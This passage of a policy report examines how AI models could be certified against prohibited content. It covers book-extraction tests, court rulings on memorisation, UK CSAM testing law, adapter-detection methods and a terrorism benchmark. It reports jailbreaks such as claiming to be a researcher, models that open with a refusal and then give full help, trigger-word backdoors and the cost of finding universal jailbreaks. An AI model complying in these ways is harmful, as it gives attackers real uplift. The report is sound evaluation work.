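Larger models usually memorised more, and newer Llama models typically memorised more than older ones of similar size. But size explains only part of the variation. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 3.9% and 5.8% in similarly large models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. An examiner would therefore have to test every model against every text.

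When the team tested random passages from the whole of Books3, they could extract only about 0.6% of them from Llama 3.1 70B. A certificate based on this average would be misleading, because the model would look almost clean even though it held an entire novel.

The result also depends on how much text the examiner supplies. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

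Someone who extracted a book in 50-token pieces would need to have half of it already. But Cooper and colleagues also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly all of *Harry Potter* from the first few words, by repeatedly feeding the model its own output. The result scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case. If a model had memorised a banned manual this well, a user who knew only the opening could recover the rest. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered between 4.0% and 95.8% of the same book from four hosted models.

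### When a match means memorisation

A capable model can sometimes complete a sentence it has never seen because the sentence is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore run each test a second time on similar text that the model cannot have seen.

They tested this on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. With ten-token suffixes, the model exactly completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was no better than guessing. With 50-token suffixes, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and one supposedly unseen passage, which turned out to have a copy in the training data.

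The comparison can give each passage a formal error rate. Suppose the examiner scores *N* unseen passages, and *k* of them score at least as high as the passage under test. Then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*N* + 1)

If none of 5,000 unseen passages scores as high as the tested passage, *p* = 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. This is the chance that the tested passage would score highest if it were also unseen and of the same kind. The calculation is less reliable the more the unseen passages differ in kind from the tested text.

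For whole books, the team compared each book with a later one by the same author. The highest score for any unseen passage in Llama 3.1 70B was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the author, so the earlier threshold of 0.1% was far higher than necessary. By the new standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*.

Nobody could extract most of that text by prompting the model repeatedly. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing at least once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was recoverable word for word. The issuer of a certificate would have to specify whether it means that the weights show no sign of a text or that nobody can recover the text within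 a stated number of attempts.

The weaker of these assurances is risky for an open-weight model, because users can change the weights as well as prompt the model again. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu and Mireshghallah, 2026) found that fine-tuning led models to reproduce up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. An examiner can therefore infer little about a modified copy from a low score on the released file.

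Exact matching also misses near-exact copies. In these experiments, the software picked only from the 40 likeliest tokens at each step, so one unlikely character could reduce the probability of an exact copy to zero. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues developed a way to include near-exact copies with little computation, allowing up to five token changes in 50. Counting these copies raised the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. For *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, the method found 1,606 additional passages, of which 1,289 had zero probability of being copied exactly. One differed from the book only by a space after a dash, and the model had a 78% chance of producing a near-exact copy of it.

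### Checking a model against a list of banned texts

A public authority could use the same method with a list of banned publications. It would test overlapping passages from each one, count exact and near-exact copies, and compare the scores with those for similar texts written after the model was trained. The certificate would state the list, the file of weights, the prefix length, the number of attempts it assumes and the highest coverage of any single text.

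The amount of computing needed is manageable. Cooper and colleagues' 2025 study used 394 days of processor time for more than 3,000 experiments, or about three hours each. The authority could test an open-weight model without the developer's help. For a hosted model, the company would have to supply the probabilities, which its public service may not show.

The examiner must lawfully hold the banned texts. Most developers could not safely collect them, so they would have to send their weights to an authorised body. That body would also need to be careful about what it published, because if it named a model that had memorised a particular manual, offenders would know which model to download.

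Even a thorough check would miss a manual that the model paraphrased or translated, although the instructions might be just as useful to an attacker. A low score also would not prove that a text was absent from the training data. David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* is in Books3, which Meta used to train Llama, yet the 2025 study found almost no memorisation of it in any model.

A high score also does not prove that the developer trained on the publication itself. Phi 4's developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but the model could reproduce parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Those parts were quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably seen elsewhere. The hypothetical model Heron picked up its banned manual in the same way.

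Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues limit how often their test finds memorisation where there is none, because researchers in this field consider false accusations worse than missed cases. They set no limit on how often it misses memorised text, which is the error that would most worry a child-safety authority certifying a model. A failed check would be strong evidence that the weights hold a banned text, but a pass would mean only that no listed passage exceeded a certain probability under certain conditions.

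The method needs no adaptation for banned writing, since the experiments already used text. The coverage figures transfer less well, because famous novels are quoted all over the web and repetition makes memorisation more likely. A model may have memorised much less of an obscure manual.

### Why membership inference cannot certify absence

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular item was in the training data, regardless of whether the model can reproduce it. A typical test checks whether the model predicts the item unusually well. If such tests were reliable, a certifier could run them on every banned text and report whether any had been used.

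Membership inference attacks are not reliable enough for certification. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested them on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and found that in most settings they barely beat random guessing. One reason is that developers train on huge datasets and go through them only a few times, so a single document leaves little trace. Another is that unseen text can overlap with training text, since a new article may share many phrases with old ones. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, had more success when they combined weak signals from many paragraphs across a document or collection. That might help detect a large archive of propaganda, but not one short story.

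A negative result from a weak test is especially poor evidence that a text was absent from the training data. Suppose the test flags 10% of the texts that were in the training data and 5% of those that were not. If an examiner thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer trained on a banned manual, a negative result lowers that probability only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or about 49%.

There is also no good way to measure the error rate for a particular large model. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that finding the rate of false accusations would require knowing how the developer chose the rest of the data and training new models without the disputed item, which is prohibitively expensive. The paper makes exceptions for random strings planted in the data beforehand, watermarked data, and cases where the model reproduces the item. All three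 can prove that an item was used, but a certifier needs to prove that it was not, and banned material already in circulation carries no planted strings.

### The courts in Munich and London

In November 2025, two courts reached different conclusions about whether a model contains the works in its training data. In Munich, GEMA, which manages songwriters' rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests for them, and the court did not require GEMA to show where in the model they were.

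The court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025). It treated both the memorised text in the weights and the text in the answers as reproductions under copyright law (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). Part of the evidence was similar to an extraction probability, because the tokens in the memorised lyrics had probabilities that were "often close to 100%", according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

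OpenAI appealed, arguing that its models learn statistical relationships and store no retrievable copies (Deutschlandfunk, *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten*, April 2026). The appeal was still undecided when the same Munich chamber ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026 (Rhein-Zeitung, *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno*). The Suno ruling was not final either.

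The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, but it still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The High Court accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an "article" under the relevant law, but ruled that an infringing copy must be a copy. The judge wrote that the weights "do not store an infringing copy", in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

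The rulings conflict less than this suggests. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, notes that Getty did not argue that the weights contained a reproduction of its pictures. It argued that its claim needed only to show that making the model would have infringed copyright if Stability had done so in Britain. The London court therefore did not have to weigh evidence of memorisation like that in Munich.

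Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. The judge who granted it said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", according to Tobitt (2025). Getty was due to argue the case before the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*).

Neither case concerned criminal law, which defines possession and prohibited material in its own way and usually also considers what the accused knew. But the reasoning could influence a court deciding whether someone who downloads a model trained on illegal material possesses that material.

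Under the Munich approach, whether the weights hold a copy would depend on what they can reproduce. If a model could recite a banned manual, everyone who downloaded the model would have a copy of the manual, even if they never asked for it. They would not have a copy if the developer had trained on the manual but the model had retained nothing recognisable. The claim about the weights would therefore matter more to users than the claim about the training data.

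The London judgment also implies that training on illegal material would not, by itself, make a model an illegal copy. It leaves open what a court should do if someone proves that a particular item can be recovered from the model. If Getty wins its appeal, a model could count as an infringing copy because of how the developer made it, even if the weights retain nothing. A similar rule for CSAM would make every model trained on it an illegal copy, even if an extraction test found nothing. But Getty's argument depends on the wording of a copyright statute, so a criminal court would have little reason to adopt it without new legislation.

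Such a rule could also treat local and hosted models differently. Taylor Wessing (2026) observes that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brings the weights into Britain, since the web version runs on servers abroad. Each download of an open-weight model could be another illegal copy.

A possession rule based on memorisation would also need a threshold. The Munich lyrics were an easy case because the model produced them on request. Much of *The Da Vinci Code* is in Llama 3.1 70B only in the sense that its probability is far higher than chance, though still too low for any user to sample it in a lifetime. A legislature would have to decide whether a person who has the model possesses text like that.

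## Testing a model when its output would be illegal

An extraction test compares a model with existing texts, so the examiner never has to generate a new one. The claim tested here, however, concerns material that does not exist yet. The obvious way to check it is to ask the model for prohibited content many times and count how often it complies. If that content is child abuse images, the tester creates an illegal image each time the model complies.

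A tester who creates such an image, even inadvertently, could commit an offence, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). Most companies have therefore used what AISI calls "indirect and imperfect methods", such as the experiment that asked filtered models for images of children wearing glasses. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) concludes that developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

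Britain has chosen to exempt some testers from the law. A group of American researchers has instead looked for a way to judge a model without generating any images.

### Britain's power to authorise testers

The testing provisions of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026, but no one can test under them until a minister makes regulations giving authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. Testers could then investigate whether someone made or adapted a model to create prohibited material, or whether a model could be used to create it. The second purpose covers general-purpose models, so an authorised tester could check the test claim directly.

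The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, change or withdraw it, and charge fees to cover the government's costs. The regulations can also make it a crime to break the conditions, punishable by at most a fine. The UK government wanted this option in case an authorised tester seriously failed to follow the safety rules.

Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft, but they do not vote on individual authorisations, which the government regards as an administrative matter. Officials could therefore decide most of what would make a test useful, such as who may run it and how they must store the results. AISI expects the government to authorise "a small number of organisations" and is helping the Home Office consult experts on the conditions. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names the IWF as a possible tester, alongside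 AI developers.

A brief search in December 2026 found no regulations or authorised testers, although it could have missed them. AISI's own researchers had evidently not benefited from the new power by July. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) used only harmless stand-ins because they could not study abuse models directly.

The power covers text as well as images. An earlier version of the bill dealt only with testing for image generators, and the government widened it in November 2025 to include extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. In *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, the Home Office minister Hanson listed grooming advice among the outputs people could test for under the wider version. The offences in the Act include publishing obscene material, sending indecent messages over a public network and possessing a paedophile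 manual, all of which can involve text. The defence would matter most for manuals, because merely possessing one is illegal.

The list contains no terrorism offences. A minister can amend it, but the government justified that power as a way to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images. Someone who tests a model by getting it to write an attack manual would have to rely on the "reasonable excuse" defence in the Terrorism Act 2000. That defence may well be enough, and Tech Against Terrorism has already built a benchmark for terrorist content. But if the police disagreed, the tester would have no official authorisation to show them.

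For open-weight models, it also matters whether an authorised tester may fine-tune a copy to see how easily the safeguards can be removed. The Act's wording could permit this, because the list includes the new offence of making an image generator as well as the older offences of making and possessing indecent photographs of children. The regulations could therefore protect a tester who deliberately made a dangerous copy. If the government allows only prompting, authorised tests could support the test claim but would reveal little about the resistance claim.

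### The call for compulsory testing

The testing provisions do not require developers to submit models or anyone to publish the results, and they set no pass mark. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British child-protection charity, welcomed the reform but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

The argument for compulsory testing is strong, because a developer that expects its model to fail has little reason to volunteer. Compulsory testing would work best for companies with a business in Britain, and much less well for a model that an anonymous group releases abroad, which anyone in Britain could still download. A voluntary scheme could have some effect even on such a model if hosting sites or large customers refused models without a certificate.

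Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the government announced an amendment to the same bill that would require chatbot providers to protect users from illegal content. The duty would fall on service providers, and a person who runs a model at home does not have one.

### The offence of possessing an image generator

The Act's ban on "CSA image-generators" deals with models that someone has already adapted for abuse. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who train ordinary models on large collections of abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The IWF found a webpage linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

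The offence depends on what someone made or adapted a model for, so it does not apply to companies that never intended abuse. A developer can therefore comply with the ban without showing that its model is safe.

The offence is otherwise broad, covering things made for "facilitating the creation of" abuse images as well as those that create them. An adapter trained on innocent photographs of one child could therefore be illegal if its maker intended other people to use it for abuse. A language model adapted to write prompts for abuse images might be illegal for the same reason.

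People accused of possessing or supplying a generator have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Another defence protects someone who received a generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The Act also provides defences for work to prevent or investigate crime, for the intelligence services and for Ofcom's online safety work. It has no defence specifically for developers testing their own models, so they would need the separate testing power.

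### Testing in the United States

American researchers have had no comparable scheme to rely on. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) state in *Evaluation without Generation* that attempting to generate CSAM is illegal in the United States regardless of intent or success. On this view, a tester could commit a crime by making a request even if the model refuses it. They cite a paper about evaluating AI models for this claim, so it is better evidence of how researchers understand the law than of the law itself. "We had to throw out the entire toolkit", Suriyakumar said in MIT's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*.

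The restriction also limited the team's choice of methods. An existing method for judging adapters without generating images needed a few sample pictures of the target subject, which nobody could lawfully supply for CSAM. Other methods improve their accuracy by adjusting the model's inputs. The team avoided this because the adjusted inputs might have led the model to generate CSAM, and a court might have treated the adjustment as evidence of intent.

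Text is different, because the American definition of CSAM covers only visual depictions. A researcher who asks a language model for an abusive story is not attempting to make CSAM under that definition, though obscenity law might still apply. In Canada, where the definition includes written material, the researcher would need to rely on the legitimate-purpose defence. A researcher would therefore need legal advice for each country involved, even when the model and the questions are the same.

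### How Gaussian probing works

Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn designed a method called Gaussian probing to detect adapters trained on CSAM.

The image generators they studied start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. At every step, the data passes through many layers of calculation, and each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. To examine an adapter, the team loads it into the model it was made for, supplies random noise without a prompt and records the activations at chosen layers. They repeat this with many random inputs and average the results:

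*Φ* = (1/*mT*) × the sum of *H*(*t*, *j*) over all steps *t* and inputs *j*

Here *m* is the number of random inputs, *T* is the number of steps, and *H*(*t*, *j*) is the list of activations at step *t* for input *j*. The average, *Φ*, serves as a fingerprint of the adapter. The team trains a simple classifier on the fingerprints of adapters whose contents are known and uses it to classify new adapters.

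Noise is a sensible input because image generators always start from it. An adapter trained on one kind of picture changes how the model processes noise, even without a prompt. If two adapters were trained on similar subjects, they should shift the model's activations in similar directions. Testing without prompts is also useful because, as *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) notes, offenders may disguise the prompts that produce illegal images.

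The team never turns the activations into a picture, and Suriyakumar told MIT that they never run the model to the end. A British user would need to be careful about where they stop the model, because the Protection of Children Act's rule on data that can be converted into a photograph might apply to the activations.

### Checking for shortcuts

A classifier can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, the people who make one kind of adapter might tend to use different settings, and the classifier might learn to recognise those settings. An offender could then escape detection by changing them.

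Suriyakumar and colleagues investigated this with legal material. In a controlled study, they trained 1,000 adapters on adult pornography and 1,000 on ordinary pictures, varying the settings at random. They compared Gaussian probing with a second classifier they made, which used a compressed version of the weights without running the model. Both could separate the two groups, and the weight-based classifier sometimes did better on new collections of pictures. But on two of the three image generators, it could also tell apart two collections of the same kind, which suggested that it was recognising particular collections. Gaussian probing was close to chance at that task, as expected if it responds to the pictures' subject.

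They then collected about 1,000 adapters from CivitAI, a website where people share image models. The adult adapters typically made larger changes to the model's weights. A classifier given only the size of the change in each layer did about as well as the competing method that used the weights themselves.

To see how much this mattered, the team rescaled every adapter's changes to a standard size and retested both classifiers. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen adult adapter a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The weight-based classifier's AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

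This is good evidence that Gaussian probing does not depend on the size of the changes. The team tested no other deliberate disguise, and they ask other researchers to report weaknesses privately so they can fix them before offenders find out.

### The test on real abuse adapters

For the final test, organisations with legal authority to hold CSAM adapters let the team examine some without possessing them or seeing any abuse images. The team compared these with about 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from CivitAI.

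| Image generator | CSAM adapters | Random inputs | CSAM adapters detected | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 512 | 100% | under 1% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 512 | 100% | under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 4 | 100% | 4.2% |

The 100% is the classifier's recall, the share of CSAM adapters that it detected. Its overall accuracy also depends on how many harmless adapters it flags, and it flagged about 2–4% of the adult adapters as CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues think some of these flags may be correct, since people could have uploaded CSAM adapters to CivitAI under an adult label, but nobody has yet checked.

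The samples are small. By the same reasoning as for Heron's 10,000 refusals, perfect results are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a miss rate of up to about 15% for 18 adapters, 8% for 34 and 4% for 74. These limits hold only if the adapters are a fair sample of those in circulation. If a few offenders made most of them, they might resemble each other more than they resemble other offenders' adapters.

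The test also could not rule out a shortcut, in which the method separates the adapters by something other than abuse. The CSAM adapters and the comparison adapters reached the team by different routes, so they might differ in unrelated ways, such as the software used to train them. The controlled study makes this less likely for two of the generators, but for SDXL, Gaussian probing seemed to respond partly to the particular collection of pictures. For security reasons, the team published almost nothing about where the CSAM adapters came from, so outsiders cannot look for such differences. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the result as evidence that the groups can be separated under these conditions and do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

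### Specialised for abuse or merely capable of it

The classifier learns from adapters labeled by whether someone trained them directly on the prohibited category. In effect, it checks whether an adapter was trained directly on that kind of data. It does not estimate what the combined model could produce, so an adapter can pass even if the base model can already generate abuse images.

This leaves out some of the most important routes to abuse. Creţu and colleagues restored much of a filtered model's ability with 1,000 ordinary pictures of children. An adapter made that way is made without abuse images, so passing it would be correct under Gaussian probing's own definition. Suriyakumar and colleagues also exclude merged models and adapters used together.

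The developer of a general image model therefore cannot use Gaussian probing to certify it. The team says further work is needed to find out whether anyone can judge an original model without generating images. One difficulty is that a classifier has many thousands of adapters to learn from but far fewer original models, and nobody has reliable labels for which of those models can produce CSAM.

The British image-generator offence has a similar gap, although the offence depends on the maker's purpose. An adapter trained on innocent photographs could be illegal if someone made it to facilitate abuse, and still pass the probe. A general model that is merely capable of producing CSAM would pass the probe and fall outside the offence. Only the testing power could deal with that model, once the government authorises someone to use it.

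### Reading an adapter without running it

Gaussian probing requires a graphics processor and many passes through the model. Africa and colleagues at AISI tried reading the adapter's weights directly, which takes less computation.

An adapter changes a layer by adding a grid of numbers, Δ*W*, to its weights. In the simplest case,

Δ*W* = *γwa*ᵀ

where *a* is the pattern in the input that activates the change, *w* is what the change adds to the layer's output, and *γ* is its strength. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition recovers the direction of *w*, regardless of the strength. Real adapters are more complicated, but Africa and colleagues found that the strongest direction in each layer carried most of the information about an adapter's subject. They joined these directions into a fingerprint and trained a classifier on it. An offender who rescales an adapter does not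 change the fingerprint, because the directions stay the same.

Their main test used 300 adapters trained on computer-generated faces of children, youths and adults. The classifier distinguished the age groups with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. Across 957 adapters on seven kinds of subject, Gaussian probing did slightly better, with 0.986 against 0.976. Combining the two gave at least 0.993, so each method detects something the other misses.

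Africa and colleagues also made adapters that produced a certain age group only in response to a secret word. The average score fell to 0.83, but it was still 0.96 for adapters whose hidden age group was children. Two other evasion methods worked moderately well, and the team withheld the details.

All this concerns age, but an image must also be sexual to be CSAM. A website that relied on the age classifier alone would flag adapters that parents made from family photographs. Africa and colleagues say their results do not guarantee detection of adapters that combine children with sexual content. They also have not tested stacked or repeatedly fine-tuned adapters. So there is better evidence on how the AISI method handles disguised adapters, but Gaussian probing has the advantage of having been tested on real CSAM adapters.

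### Screening uploads

Suriyakumar and colleagues see hosting sites as the most immediate users of such a test. CivitAI reports that its users train hundreds of thousands of adapters in a month, and the researchers say the site depends on reports from users and outsiders to find harmful ones. People may already have downloaded a harmful adapter by the time someone reports it.

A model's description is a poor substitute for inspecting the model, because the uploader writes it. Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting site and found detailed training records for only 21% of them.

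A site could run the AISI calculation on every upload, since it takes little compute, and use Gaussian probing on those that look suspicious. It could hold back any adapter with a high score while staff examined the description, the training record and the uploader's other files. Each type of image generator would need its own classifier, and the site would have to retrain the classifiers as new generators appeared.

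False alarms would be the main practical problem. Suppose people upload 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are specialised for CSAM. A classifier that detects all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will also flag 999 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the flagged adapters will be abusive. At the 4.2% error rate for FLUX.1-dev, only about 2% will be. Most people whose uploads the site held back would have done nothing wrong, and the site could not settle doubtful cases by generating a few pictures. It could instead send the few adapters that remained suspicious after its own review to authorised testers, who could examine what each one produces.

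The law gives sites mixed incentives to screen. Under the British offence, a website is not guilty of storing a generator that a user uploaded if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. A site that never screens may therefore avoid liability. A site that does screen has to decide whether a high score counts as knowledge, even though most high scores could be false alarms. According to the Society for Computers & Law, Ofcom plans to require certain services to use automated tools to find previously unknown CSAM, probably from early 2027. Those tools look for abusive content, so they might not detect an adapter.

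Screening also misses adapters that never reach the site, which offenders can train at home and exchange privately. Africa and colleagues suggest that their method could help with these too, since it needs only the adapter file. Police might use it to pick out suspicious adapters on a seized computer, which would help them enforce the ban on possessing image generators. A high score would be a reason to investigate further, but it would not prove in court what the adapter was for.

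### Could the same approach work for language models?

A language model takes in tokens, so researchers would need a substitute for random noise, such as random words or unrelated passages. They would then compare the model's activations with and without the adapter. The idea is plausible, since Africa and colleagues cite several studies, including some on language models, in which narrow fine-tuning left readable traces inside a model. But all the error rates above come from image adapters and can't be applied to abusive or terrorist writing.

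A bigger difficulty is that offenders may not need a specialised text model. Without using any abusive text, they can fine-tune a good general model to comply with any request, as the stranger did with Heron. A probe might detect that the refusals are gone, but it could not show whether the person who removed them wanted to write abuse, crime novels or reports on computer security.

Fine-tuning a model to produce terrorist manuals could leave a more distinctive trace if the model lacks the technical knowledge and the offender has to supply it. A probe would still have to distinguish an attack manual from lawful writing about chemistry or military history.

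With a language model, unlike an image generator, an examiner can calculate the probability that the model assigns to an existing text without generating anything, as in the tests for memorised books. An authorised body that lawfully held a collection of prohibited texts could make this calculation with and without a suspicious adapter. It would also need similar but lawful texts for comparison, such as survivors' memoirs and academic studies of terrorism. If the adapter made only the prohibited texts much more probable, its maker had probably trained it on similar material. This proposal would need testing, and it would share the main limitation of Gaussian probing. An adapter that only removed refusals might barely change the probabilities.

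For a general language model, then, the most informative test is still to ask it for prohibited writing and judge the answers. In Britain and the United States, the legal obstacles are smaller for text than for images, but they remain. The tester also has to decide what to ask and how many bad answers should count as a failure.

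## A pass mark for terrorist content: the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, has already chosen questions and set a pass mark for terrorist material. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced a pilot in July 2026, and the organisation ran a much larger test that October. Both tests asked language models written questions, so their results apply directly to text. They are relevant to the test claim, which is that a model did not produce prohibited content when testers tried to get it.

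Developers already do some of their own testing. GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, looked at several system cards, which are the reports companies publish with new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content, and Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mention it as a scenario for adversarial testing. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has nothing similar. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in these cards, so a reader cannot tell whether they tested for the same thing.

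### The questions and the grading

Tech Against Terrorism began by listing about 150 ways people could misuse AI for terrorism, and the pilot covered 26 of them. The testers put nearly 2,500 English-language requests to 27 models. Each request was "single-shot", meaning the testers asked once and did not follow up or try again after a refusal.

Graders then judged how much more each answer would help an attacker than an ordinary web search would, which the organisation calls uplift. About a third of the answers gave usable uplift, 57% were full refusals, and roughly one in ten was not a refusal but added little to a search.

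The pilot also shows that the refusal rate depends on how a tester counts refusals. In 15% of cases the model opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied everything the user asked for. The pilot report treats such refusals as cosmetic, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). A tester who read only the first sentence of each answer would have reported a refusal rate of 72% instead of 57%.

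Refusal rates also varied by type of weapon. Models declined about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms. A certificate that gave one average for all weapons would hide these differences.

In October the testers used 627 requests and changed the scoring. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes a score out of 100 for how consistently a model refuses, weighted by the severity of the subject. In its simplest form, such a score would be

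*S* = 100 × (total weight of the requests refused) / (total weight of all requests)

A model fails if it scores below 90, or if it gives even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. The second condition is stricter, because if every request had the same weight, a model could answer 62 of the 627 requests and still score just over 90.

### The October results

The testers tried 162 models and ranked 134 of them, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. Of the ranked models, 81 failed. The National reports that all 81 gave a complete answer to at least one request, another 51 gave useful advice, and the remaining two, both Anthropic models, passed provisionally.

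The 81 failures cover a wide range of behaviour, because a model that failed once on a mass-casualty question is grouped with one that answered almost everything. According to LBC, 41 models gave four or more answers that a terrorist could use without further information, and 24 gave a complete answer to a user who had openly said they intended to cause mass harm.

The three-way result also means that a model can score high without passing. Falcon3-7B, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, scored 99 but was not one of the two that passed.

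News accounts differ on whether open-weight models did worse than closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. CBS News reports that the two groups scored similarly, while Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo*, which draws on a WIRED story about the same results, says the large companies' closed models did better on average. Either way, the difference was small compared with the effect of removing a model's refusals.

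Enter.co also reports that some models properly refused to discuss mass-casualty attacks but went on to help with radicalisation. The automatic failure for a single complete answer applies only to mass-casualty subjects, so a model with this weakness could avoid it.

The benchmark records only whether a model supplies what the user requested. CBS News reports that it does not test whether anyone could use the answer. A model could therefore fail by giving an answer full of technical mistakes. A public authority can tolerate this error because it makes the test stricter, but it also means that the benchmark does not match the law. The British offence of possessing terrorist information covers only information likely to be useful to a terrorist, and a hopelessly wrong manual might not qualify. Some of the benchmark's other requests, such as one about making a fake charity look legitimate, are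 for help with a crime, and the answer might not be a banned text.

The benchmark does not cover sexual writing about children, so a good result does not show whether a model can produce it. A certifier could build a similar test for such writing, with the necessary legal precautions.

Another weakness of scoring only refusals is that a model could get 100 by refusing everything. Scale Labs publishes a comparable test called FORTRESS, which gives each model one score for potentially harmful answers and another for refusing harmless requests. Some models do well on the first and badly on the second. If a certificate reported only the first, a developer could earn it with a model that refuses to answer historians and counter-terrorism analysts. FORTRESS also keeps some questions private so developers cannot train their models on them. A public authority would need to do the same, because a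 model trained on the test questions could pass without being any safer on others.

### Stating a purpose as a jailbreak

The 627 requests consist of about 209 requests, each in three versions. According to Enter.co, the user declared a terrorist purpose in one version, presented the request as part of a clandestine operation in another, and claimed to be a safety researcher in the third.

The stated terrorist got a usable answer in just under 2% of cases, and the stated researcher in 16.9%, or 8.9 times as often, The National reports. For an average model, that is about four usable answers in 209 for the terrorist and 35 for the researcher. (These averages must leave out most of the copies whose refusals somebody had removed. Thirteen models that answer nearly everything would have raised the first figure above 9% on their own.)

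The pilot found the same effect. The share of requests that models complied with rose from 17% to 42% when the testers presented the same requests as research. These figures can't be compared with October's because the models, requests and grading all changed.

Claiming to be a researcher is about the simplest jailbreak possible, since it requires no technical skill and nobody checks the claim. Developers have a reason to leave this opening because they want their models to help people who study terrorism, and British law also treats academic research as a possible excuse for having terrorist material. A court can investigate whether a defendant really is an academic, but a model has only the user's word. The provider of a hosted model could ask for proof of identity, or notice when a supposed researcher asks for one weapon after another, but nobody is there to do either when the model runs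 locally.

A model's failure rate depends on how the user asks. A developer that tested only with users who say they are terrorists could truthfully report that its model refused 98% of the time, but that figure would be almost irrelevant to how the model responds to a plotter who doesn't admit it. Averaging the three versions is better but still understates the risk, because an attacker will settle on the version that works. A certificate should give the result for the version with the highest failure rate.

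FAR.AI, a research non-profit, has tried to measure how hard it is to find the remaining jailbreaks, the ones nobody thought to test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that automatically recombines the components of known jailbreaks. The team sent several hundred thousand prompts to four hosted models, looking for a "universal" jailbreak, which they define as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical or cyber attacks. They then calculated what finding one would cost an attacker with the same toolkit.

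An attacker needed only $58 to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every field tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also jailbroken for less than $300. The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

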